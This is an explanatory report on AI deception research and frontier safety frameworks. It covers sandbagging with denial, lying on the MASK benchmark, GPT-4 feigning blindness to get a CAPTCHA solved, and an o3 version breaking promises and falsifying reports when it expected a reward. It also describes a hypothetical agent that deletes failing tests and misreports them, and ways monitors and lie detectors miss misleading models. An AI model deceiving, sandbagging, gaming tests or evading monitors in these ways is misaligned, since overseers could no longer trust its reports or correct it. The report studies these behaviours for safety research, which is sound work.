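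Counterexamples like this show only that a method could fail. The Center is looking for methods that work even in the worst case, but ordinary training might still produce an honest reporter. The evidence so far is mixed. The probes that learned Alice's opinion made much the same mistake as a reporter that says what people believe. But *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that one direction in a model's activations separates falsehoods people once believed from other falsehoods, and that this direction is almost unrelated to the one for truth. Models may therefore represent what is true separately from what some people believe, which an honest reporter would need. The paper cautions that its probes might be tracking coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

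### What a model's report about itself is worth

A model's statements about its own abilities are among the least reliable it makes. People wrote most of its pretraining text before the model existed, so the AI systems described there are weaker. Later training may correct this, or may teach the model to say whatever its developer prefers. Levinstein and Herrmann expect a model asked about its beliefs to give an answer that fits its training, and they doubt that it would examine its internal state.

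Developers could improve these reports by asking a model to predict which of 1,000 programming tasks it will complete, having it attempt them, and rewarding accurate predictions. That would make its reports about similar tasks more useful, but testers can already measure those abilities directly. They most need reports about abilities they can't test. For those, they still couldn't tell a model that reports what it can do from one that reports what its testers expect, because either could have a perfect record on the tasks they can check.

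A model can also deny an ability that it has. Some models that Cooney and colleagues trained sandbagged on maths questions in English and denied it when asked. Their written reasoning mentioned the underperformance on 94% of new maths questions, so an evaluator would have learned much more from the reasoning than from the answer. This works only while models write such reasoning down. A true report can also mislead, for example if a model says that it failed every test but not that it failed on purpose. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably mislead without stating falsehoods, which a probe for false statements might not catch.

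Using a lie detector on the denials would help only a little at present. Suppose that 10% of models that deny a dangerous ability have it, and that a detector catches half of the false denials and wrongly flags 20% of the true ones. These rates correspond to a score of 0.65, the best any detector in the table achieved on trained lying. Of 1,000 denials, the detector would clear 50 false ones and 720 true ones, so a cleared denial would still have a 6.5% chance of being false, compared with 10% before the test.

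A model's admission that it has a dangerous ability is more useful than a denial, because evaluators can ask the model to demonstrate the ability. If it produces a working attack, they no longer need to trust what it said, and if it can't, they have lost little time. A safety framework could therefore reasonably treat an admission as a reason for more testing, while giving a denial almost no weight as evidence that the model is below the threshold.

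## When a false statement counts as deception

A model that wrongly denies having a dangerous ability may be mistaken, guessing, or trying to keep its developers from finding out. People use "deception" for some or all of these cases, although the three call for different responses.

Suppose a company's coding agent repairs some software and tells an engineer that all 40 tests passed. In fact, three failed. The agent could have come to write this in any of five ways:

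| Term | How the false report came about |
|---|---|
| Error | The agent misread the results |
| Indifference to truth | It never ran the tests and wrote what such reports usually say |
| Lie | It read the results correctly and asserted something it disbelieved |
| Deception | It made the report so that the engineer would believe it and install the repair |
| Scheming | It did so as part of a hidden plan of its own, such as getting a secret login into the company's systems |

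*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition of scheming as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". Scheming usually involves deception, but an agent can deceive someone without any larger plan.

An agent can also deceive without lying. If it deleted the three failing tests and reported that every remaining test passed, the report would be true but would still mislead the engineer. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes an experiment in which a game character misled other characters, all of them run by language models. About 96% of the successful deceptions relied on misdirection, such as true statements with a misleading emphasis, rather than fabrication, so fact-checking would have missed nearly all of them.

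### The causal definition

In 2023, the computer scientist Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues proposed a definition of deception that depends only on behaviour. As Starace and colleagues restate it, an agent deceives a target about a claim if:

1. the agent intentionally causes the target's decision;
2. the target believes the claim, and the claim is false;
3. the agent does not believe the claim.

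Someone believes a claim, in this sense, if they act as they would after seeing that it was true, and would have acted differently after seeing that it was false. The engineer believes that the tests passed if she installs the repair but would not have installed it had she seen the failures. If she installs every repair whatever the test results, she has no such belief, and the agent can't deceive her about them.

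We can test whether the agent intentionally caused her decision by asking what it would have done if she had been certain to install the repair anyway. If it would have been just as willing to report the failures, it made the false report to get the repair installed. If it would still have insisted on reporting a pass, it had some other reason.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates this with a war game. A weak player gains one point for retreating and two for not being attacked, and the enemy attacks only players who retreat. Retreating earns one point and defending earns two, so the weak player bluffs by defending. If the enemy were certain not to attack, retreating would earn three points and defending only two, so the player would retreat. The player therefore bluffs to prevent the attack.

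The third condition is easier to meet than it looks. The player would also defend if it were strong, so its choice doesn't depend on its strength, and by this definition it has no belief about its strength. Similarly, a coding agent that always reports success without looking at the test results does not believe the tests passed. If it reports success to get its repairs installed, it deceives the engineer even though it is not lying.

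Starace and colleagues' version for algorithms is stricter because it requires that the algorithm would behave differently if the claim were true. That would exclude the agent that always reports success, even though its reports are exactly as misleading as those of an agent that reads the results and lies about every failure.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the agent's instructions cast it as Max, a programmer who will lose his job if a client hears about another failure. The agent falsely tells the client that the tests passed. It may be deceiving the client, or it may be writing dialogue for Max in what it takes to be a story.

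In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a prompt that cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent hiding a possible security breach from the president. Gemini assured the president that the documents were safe, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. After prompts of this kind, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always brought it back to its own identity. But when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, the researchers found it very hard to make it stop claiming to be Qwen. They suspect that this prompt changed what the model believed about itself, which would make its false statement an error rather than deception.

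The causal definition helps a little here. If a researcher wrote the client's messages, nobody is deceived, because nobody acquires a false belief. If a real client reads the report, the client is misled, but it is still unclear whether the agent was trying to mislead them.

In another case, the agent's operator tells it to leave three faults in the software and report success to the client. If the agent would have made the same report even to a client who was certain to accept the work, it was following an instruction, and the intention to deceive was the operator's. Shkolnikov (2026) compares such a model to a person reading out a misleading script in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar objection to a study of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in which a model answered dangerous questions wrongly after researchers told it to.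 The result may show only that models follow instructions.

The hardest case is an agent whose training rewarded false reports. For example, an automatic grader may have checked only the agent's final message and given points whenever it claimed success. The agent might have learned to mislead readers, or merely to end its work with a certain sentence.

Smith and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on animals between behaviour that comes from instinct or habit and behaviour meant to influence what others believe. An opossum plays dead by instinct, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Researchers can tell these apart by changing what the audience knows. If the coding agent reports success even to an engineer who has the failed results on her screen, it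 is probably acting out of habit. If it does so only with engineers who can't check, its behaviour depends on what they know.

Shkolnikov suggests also checking whether false statements are more common when they bring an advantage. A program that flipped one coin to decide whether to break a rule, and another to decide whether to admit it, would break the rule and deny it a quarter of the time without any deceptive mechanism. Suppose an agent reports a pass after 30 of 100 failed runs. If it also reports a failure after 28 of 100 successful runs, it is probably unreliable. If it reports a failure after only 1 of the 100 successful runs, something is making false passes more likely than false failures. The agent could still have picked up that habit from text in which most reports are cheerful, so the tester would also have to vary what the engineer can check.

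The causal definition doesn't clearly settle whether this agent's false report was intentional. Under that definition, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. More training with a better grader would probably change the false reports, but if they are merely a habit, they would continue without it. The answer therefore depends on whether the training process counts as part of the agent.

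### Whether deception requires beliefs and intentions

Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, think researchers have been too quick to call models deceptive. In their view, an agent deceives only if it misleads someone while privately having an accurate picture of the facts, so a misleading output alone doesn't establish deception.

"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected such episodes without working out how often they would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, who had hoped to hold conversations with his chimpanzee Nim, eventually recorded and counted everything Nim signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence"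 was a repeated request for an orange.

Evidence about AI can have similar faults. GPT-4 pretended to be blind to get a worker hired online to solve a CAPTCHA. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated it for the model. In other experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting goals and describe its wavering as resistance to shutdown. A model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better, but this would not alarm anyone.

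They don't claim that models can't scheme, and they think better-controlled experiments could demonstrate scheming. Shkolnikov is more demanding. He thinks that even good evidence that a model misleads people because doing so is useful would not show that the model came up with the strategy, which could have come from its training data or its prompt. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) also builds intention into its definition, requiring a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model "itself considers false".

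Other researchers define deception by its effects. *AI Deception* (2025) calls a system deceptive if its signals systematically create false beliefs that lead people to act in the system's favour. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) counts any creation of false beliefs, including by accidental falsehoods, but concedes that this is broader than the ordinary meaning.

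The case for such definitions in governance is that officials can apply them. Starace and colleagues note that laboratories handle a dangerous pathogen with the same precautions whether the scientist wants a vaccine or a weapon, because intentions are hard to verify. They are writing about researchers, but the argument also applies to models, since the broken software does the same damage whatever led the agent to report that it worked. Effects are also easier to measure than intentions. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) found that its measure of deception, belief misalignment, matched human judgements better than four earlier measures, and that training with it significantly reduced deception.

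Critics can reply that definitions based on effects include too much, since they would count a stick insect misleading birds or an old poker program bluffing as deception. A more serious objection is that a regulator can't tell from one case of a model misleading someone when it will do so again. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model that misleads people only on instruction is less worrying, because people can tell it to do something else.

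Defenders of the functional view can answer that a system has beliefs and intentions to the extent that attributing them to it helps predict what it does, as Smith and colleagues hold for beliefs. On that view, someone who knew how the coding agent's reports changed with the engineer's knowledge, the likely reward and the instructions would already know most of what there is to know about its intentions.

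The effects of a false statement seem sufficient for deciding whether to stop using the agent, since the engineer can't rely on its reports whether or not the statement was deception. Predicting what the agent will do in a new setting requires more than the effects, and a single incident is weak evidence. Experiments that vary one condition at a time can supply the missing evidence without settling whether the model has a mind.

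### Separating honesty from knowledge

A model can score well on a truthfulness test simply because it knows more. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty separately from knowledge by comparing a model's answers under pressure with its answers when nothing is at stake.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable claim such as the American poverty rate in 2020. In each example, the model answers one prompt that gives it a reason to state a falsehood, such as a request to write publicity for a client. It also answers three neutral prompts about the claim, plus two indirect questions if the claim is a yes-or-no matter. Another AI model then identifies the answer given in each response. The example counts as a lie if the neutral answers agree with one another and the answer under pressure contradicts them, so a model that sincerely repeats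 a mistake is considered inaccurate but honest.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or before. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Improving a model's general capability therefore does not ensure that it will become more honest.

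The scoring is lenient toward evasion because the honesty score is the share of cases in which the model did not lie. A model that dodged every question would score 100%. No model was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet neither lied nor was clearly honest in at least 27%.

The benchmark may be harsh in another respect, because the researchers built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not check for it in the model. They tried to avoid obvious fiction, but when Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, all except Gemma judged most kinds much less plausible than prompts from real companies. The secret service story, which comes from this benchmark, belongs to a group of examples that have no neutral questions because the prompt itself supplies the facts, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering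 for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains. The lie rates are good evidence that models would readily write falsehoods on request or under pressure, but weaker evidence that they meant to fool anyone.

### Why a deception detector is hard to validate

Doubts about labels also affect attempts to detect deception from a model's internal activity. To test a detector, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough clear examples of strategic deception, the kind they most want to catch. In an apparent example, the model may be acting out of habit or playing a role, or the prompt may have changed its beliefs.

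They considered several ways around this. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its aim, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could use cases where a model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive, but a detector tested only on those cases might fail on models that don't write their plans down. They could train a model to lie, but it might learn to say false things automatically, without intending to deceive. Cases from ordinary use are more realistic but have even more possible explanations. A detector that works on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but nobody could show that it did, and developers would want that evidence before halting a release because the detector had flagged a model.

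Questioning the model afterwards doesn't establish what it believed earlier. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model says it has secretly chosen a number from one to ten. Researchers can rerun the game with every step identical until the final question, and if the model names different numbers, it can't have settled on one beforehand. A coding agent's later explanation that it "knew" about the failures may likewise be something it made up when asked.

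Researchers can assume that an animal wants food or safety and work out its beliefs from what it does, but they are often unsure of both the aims and the beliefs of a language model. If they could control the model's beliefs, they could infer more about its aims from its behaviour.

### Giving a model conflicting beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models from OpenAI do what their developers and users want or what the models think their grader will reward. These are usually the same, so both kinds of model usually behave identically.

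The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks at any cost and company leaders who demanded honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader had not worked, because models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so that the copies couldn't simply imitate that behavior.

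Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The researchers tested an early and a late version of o3 from the same reinforcement learning run, neither of which had received safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
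|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly sided with the grader, even against the company's leaders. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, and in harmless choices of programming style averaged over 14 tests, although the increase was small or uncertain on some of those 14.

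Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The documents may also have had side effects. Both copies of the early version broke their promises much less than before, probably because training on so much text about honesty made it more prominent.

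This is much better evidence than a single striking transcript, because the two copies differed mainly in what they believed about the grader and the leaders. It shows that the late version's honesty depended heavily on the reward it expected. It doesn't show that the model wanted the supervisor to believe the promise, which may have been only a means to the reward. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from a schemer, which seeks approval to protect some other goal.

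### Deception in the wording of thresholds

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among scientists, produced a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that an AI system must not "be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other red lines, which concern replication, power seeking, weapons and cyberattacks.

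This definition is functional, since it mentions neither lies nor intentions. It is also narrow, because the coding agent's false report to an engineer would not cross this red line, but consistently misleading its developers about its hacking ability would. The World Economic Forum (2025) treats red lines like these as limits on behaviour, but the words "be able to" make this one a limit on capability, so a model could cross it without ever having misled anyone.

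IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly that a system will not cross the red lines. This is especially difficult for the line on deception, because a model that could consistently mislead its evaluators might also mislead them about that ability.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings includes a "moderate capacity" for subterfuge, but "moderate" could mean many things. For example, an agent might succeed in hiding a failed test 90% of the time from a busy engineer but only 1% of the time from a suspicious one who reruns the tests. The threshold would be clearer if it specified whom the model must be able to fool, about what, how often and with what access. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026 alone, so it has had chances to add these details.

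OpenAI's 2025 framework has no binding threshold for deception, and lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards only among its research categories. That decision is understandable, because examples of deception are hard to label and OpenAI sets binding thresholds only for what it can measure. But as a result, the company could find clear evidence of sandbagging without having committed in advance to a response.

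### Whether a threshold can rest on propensity

A threshold based only on the ability to deceive would be of little use, because any model that can write a convincing liar in a novel has some of that ability. Ren and colleagues argue that the danger comes from propensity, meaning what a model tends to do. A developer could instead promise, for example, to withdraw a coding agent if it knowingly misreported more than one test run in 1,000.

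The figure is reasonable, though at that rate an agent making a million reports a day would still make 1,000 false ones. Testers could in principle confirm the rate with about 3,000 honest reports in a row. But that result is valid only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work, and models are increasingly able to recognise tests.

A propensity also varies with the test conditions, so it has no single value. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% or 9% of the time, depending on what it believed about the grader. A developer could meet almost any limit by choosing favourable conditions, or by training the model on the test until it learned which answers the test rewarded.

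One remedy is to limit how much behaviour changes between conditions. A developer might promise that a model's honesty would vary by no more than five percentage points with its beliefs about the grader. Good behaviour in one setting would not be enough to pass. But a model that lied equally often in both conditions would pass, so the developer would also need to limit the rate of lying. Outside evaluators would also need permission to retrain copies of the model.

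Evidence about propensity is more useful as a reason to add safeguards than as a reason to leave them out. If an agent often misreports its tests under realistic conditions, its developer has good reason to act, whether the cause is a habit or a plan. A low rate of misreporting deserves much less weight because it may depend on what the model believes during the test. If the late version of o3 had been tested only while it believed that its grader rewarded honesty, it would have kept its promise 91% of the time.

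## Deciding on safeguards when the line is unclear

Developers usually have to decide on safeguards before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold. A simple rule from decision theory applies here. Suppose the safeguards cost C, and a model past the threshold would cause a loss L without them. If p is the probability that the model is past the threshold, the safeguards prevent an expected loss of p × L. They are worth adding when

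p × L > C, or p > C / L

If the loss from leaving a model without safeguards after it has crossed the line would be 100 times the cost of the safeguards, a developer should add them once it sees more than a 1% chance that the model has crossed.

The rule assumes that the safeguards prevent the whole loss. If they prevent only half of it, the trigger rises from 1% to 2%. L is an average over everything that might follow, not the worst case, so a $500 billion disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening adds $500 million to L. The rule also assumes that whoever pays for the safeguards bears the loss. A company that would bear only a tenth of the loss would save money by waiting until the probability reached 10%, although the public would want it to act at 1%.

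Finally, the rule assumes that the developer can't wait for signs of misuse before adding safeguards. AI Lab Watch expects people to notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens, and a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. If that is right, early safeguards prevent only the first, small losses, and L is much lower than it looks. The argument is weaker for a stolen model, or for an attack that does most of its damage at once.

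### When the possible loss is very large

If the safeguards cost $50 million and L is $50 billion, the trigger is 0.1%. In the earlier invented example, a good test lowered the chance that a model was dangerous from 20% to 3%. That is still 30 times the trigger, so the developer should add the safeguards whatever the test result. The test could lower the chance below 0.1% only if it missed fewer than about 0.3% of dangerous models, and nobody could confirm that it did.

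With a loss this large, the threshold is almost always met, so it becomes a standing duty to protect every model anywhere near the frontier, much as a theatre must have fire exits whether or not anyone expects a fire.

Tests still matter for expensive measures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer could take three measures, each of which would prevent a further part of the loss:

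| Measure | Cost | Further loss prevented if the model is past the threshold | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for dangerous requests | $20 million | $5 billion | 0.4% |
| Monitoring all work by AI agents | $200 million | $4 billion | 5% |
| Delaying release by three months | $1 billion | $2 billion | 50% |

If there is a 3% chance that the model is past the threshold, only the filters are worthwhile. At 15%, monitoring is also worthwhile. The delay is not worthwhile even at 43%, the probability for a model that the earlier test had flagged. A framework that ties all three measures to one threshold will therefore add the filters too late or impose the delay too early.

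### Safety margins and early-warning thresholds

Developers rarely estimate these quantities. A common alternative is a safety margin, which means acting before a model reaches the level people fear, or adding stronger safeguards than that level seems to need. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's first framework, gives a good reason for margins, which is that other people will get more out of a model after release than its testers could. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counts adequate margins as a mark of a robust framework, but warns that their drawbacks can outweigh the reduction in risk.

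Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set a numerical safety margin in terms of effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for improvements in methods. The company planned to test its models at least every time effective compute rose fourfold. It aimed to design the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units and the tests would trigger at 10. A model just under 10 at one test would be just under 40 at the next, which would flag it before it reached 60. Training could then continue for a while as the evaluators worked.

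This plan relies on abilities growing fairly steadily with computing power. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* objected that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in computing power. Another ability might emerge over a threefold increase or less, so it could be absent at one test and fully developed before the next. The critique preferred OpenAI's plan at the time, which called for tests at every doubling.

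Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. The science of evaluation was too immature for anyone to say how large a buffer a given ability needed. Under the new wording, the company had to argue that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, but no fixed distance was set. This avoided false precision but removed a number that outsiders could have checked.

An early-warning threshold is set lower or easier than a dangerous one, so that developers have notice before a model reaches the dangerous level. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, starts with cheap preliminary tests and "pre-hazard" thresholds and defers the thresholds for hazardous abilities. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, reaching an alert threshold at Google DeepMind leads to a response plan that internal safety councils review and approve.

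Such thresholds give developers time to prepare, but how much time depends on the pace of progress. Suppose safeguards take six months to build, and models take nine months to get from the warning level to the dangerous one. The developer then has three months to spare. If the pace of progress doubles, as it roughly did at Anthropic in 2026, models reach the dangerous level in four and a half months, and the safeguards are six weeks late.

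Setting a warning level below the dangerous one leads to more false alarms. Staff prepare for dangers that never arise, and may start to ignore the warnings. It can also be as hard to tell whether a model has reached the warning level as whether it has reached the dangerous one. A mistake does less harm, however, if the response is mild, such as more testing or a plan for safeguards that the company does not yet have to put in place.

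### Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards, which it had never activated before. The threshold for these safeguards concerned help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that the model had crossed it, but could no longer rule that out because the quick biology tests were inconclusive. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older standard.

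The most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers that block dangerous content in users' requests and the model's responses. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks and has tightened security against theft of the model's weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had put these safeguards in place at a reasonable cost to the company. That made the decision fairly easy, since a low C justifies acting on a small probability. The company doubts that stricter levels will be as affordable. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which described the security needed to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible". If a developer has no way to add a safeguard, estimating p does not help it.

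The level 3 safeguards are still in force. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them, and to apply protections at least as strong to uses that could lead to novel weapons. The company never announced a clear answer to the original question about biology. The safeguards had been running for nine months and had become routine when it described the evidence as ambiguous in February 2026.

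A standing duty can still lapse in places, as it did when Anthropic ran contractors' chats without the filters for 11 months. The filters also have to improve as models become more capable. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The quality of Anthropic's safeguards now holds back its releases more than doubt about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

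### OpenAI's precaution with Astra

OpenAI had much less time to think. After a few days of surprising test results, the company concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and told the public the next day. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if the company never plans to release it, so the doubt affected research immediately.

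OpenAI moved work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted network and tool access, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and paused any work that did not meet the new requirements. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

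On 18 August, OpenAI explained how the monitoring works. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts safety, security and research staff. The staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

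Pausing one task for an hour applies the decision rule on a small scale. A pause does much less harm than a break-in, so staff don't need to be confident that anything is wrong before pausing. Continuous monitoring is a greater burden, with an overhead of about 20%. OpenAI requires it during reinforcement learning and tool-use evaluations for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports Pachocki's explanation for why OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face: the company had underestimated what the model could do. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," he said. A developer that follows the rule will do nothing if its estimate of p is far too low, however carefully it has worked out C and L. That is a good reason to make affordable safeguards standard, so that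 they don't depend on anyone's estimate.

OpenAI resolved its doubt within 25 days, when it judged that Astra was Critical, while Anthropic's doubt about biology was still unresolved after nine months. Testers can measure a model's hacking ability by letting it attack a real browser on an isolated computer, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. A precaution in cybersecurity may therefore last only until the test results are in, whereas one in biology can easily become permanent.

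When Astra came out, OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop users' legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks that did not appear directly related to cybersecurity. It planned to give more defenders, beyond its first testers, access to the most advanced cyber abilities through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company has since released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI has taken longer to rewrite the framework. On 18 August, it promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. In September, it published guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* outlined the company's protections at each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release. As of early December 2026,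 OpenAI appeared not to have published the revised framework.

Who has been doing this work is also disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### From lists of controls to safety cases

A developer can add safeguards as a precaution only if it knows which ones it needs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both found it hard to specify in advance which safeguards stronger models will need, and both are moving towards safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

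*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists the usual kinds of argument that a frontier AI model is safe. A developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Because of Astra's test results, OpenAI could not make the first argument about hacking and had to rely on the other two.

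Anthropic made the change in February 2026. It could have set easy requirements for the higher levels its old policy had left blank, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Strict requirements might have been impossible for one company to meet alone.

The new policy states that Anthropic cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be needed. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. For a model that might sabotage its developer's work, the argument can at first be simple and rest mainly on the model's limited abilities. As models improve, the developer will probably have to add monitoring, access restrictions, and evidence about how the model tends to behave.

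Anthropic does not promise that it will meet this standard whatever its competitors do. Its firmer promises are about openness. It publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and publicly grades its progress toward them. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report, which must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

Safety cases give developers more flexibility than lists of required safeguards. Suppose a list requires a filter on every answer, and the developer finds a way to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. The list would still require the filter, but a safety case would let the developer drop it if the new argument for safety is good enough. A safety case can also be stricter than a list. If attackers find a reliable way around the filter, a developer that runs it still complies with the list but no longer has a valid safety case.

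A safety case can also combine several imperfect arguments, but the combination is weaker if they can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a 10% chance that the model would use that ability without permission, and a 10% chance that the monitors would miss this. If these are independent, the chance that all three happen is 0.15%. But a model that recognises tests might use that skill to hide its ability, behave well while people watch and evade the monitors. In the worst case, the three overlap as much as possible and the chance that all of them happen is 10%, about 67 times as high.

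The main objection to safety cases is that the developer judges its own argument. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer have the final say, subject to some checks. If the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. At least 200 employees receive the full report. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

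Anthropic concedes much of this objection. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, a goal the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings its own complexity.

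*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes several internal checks in OpenAI's guidelines. Another member of the team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the people responsible for the training run must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause all the affected runs.

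A dissenting report is a good idea, since a plausible argument often looks much weaker once someone has tried to break it. But the dissenter works for the same company as everyone else. The vetoes also don't settle how much assurance is enough, a question AI Lab Watch raised about OpenAI's 2025 framework, so each reviewer still needs a standard for when to use the veto.

Outside review is one remedy, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urges governments to help build organisations that could provide it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could verify, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor today would mostly compare its own judgement with the company's. Cotra argues that the evidence has to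 be open before anyone can develop safety standards from it.

### How outsiders have rated the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the 12 would have scored 54%:

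| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap between actual and achievable scores is widest in governance, where companies could copy established practices from other industries without any advance in AI research. Yet only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits. Achievable scores are lowest in risk analysis, where the methods are still immature. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

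Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause. The law may encourage this vagueness. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The criteria follow a scheme that members of SaferAI had helped to write, and a company that disagreed with the scheme would lose marks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The assessment predates Anthropic's 2026 policy, which would probably lose marks for specifying fewer safeguards in advance but might gain some for its regular risk reports.

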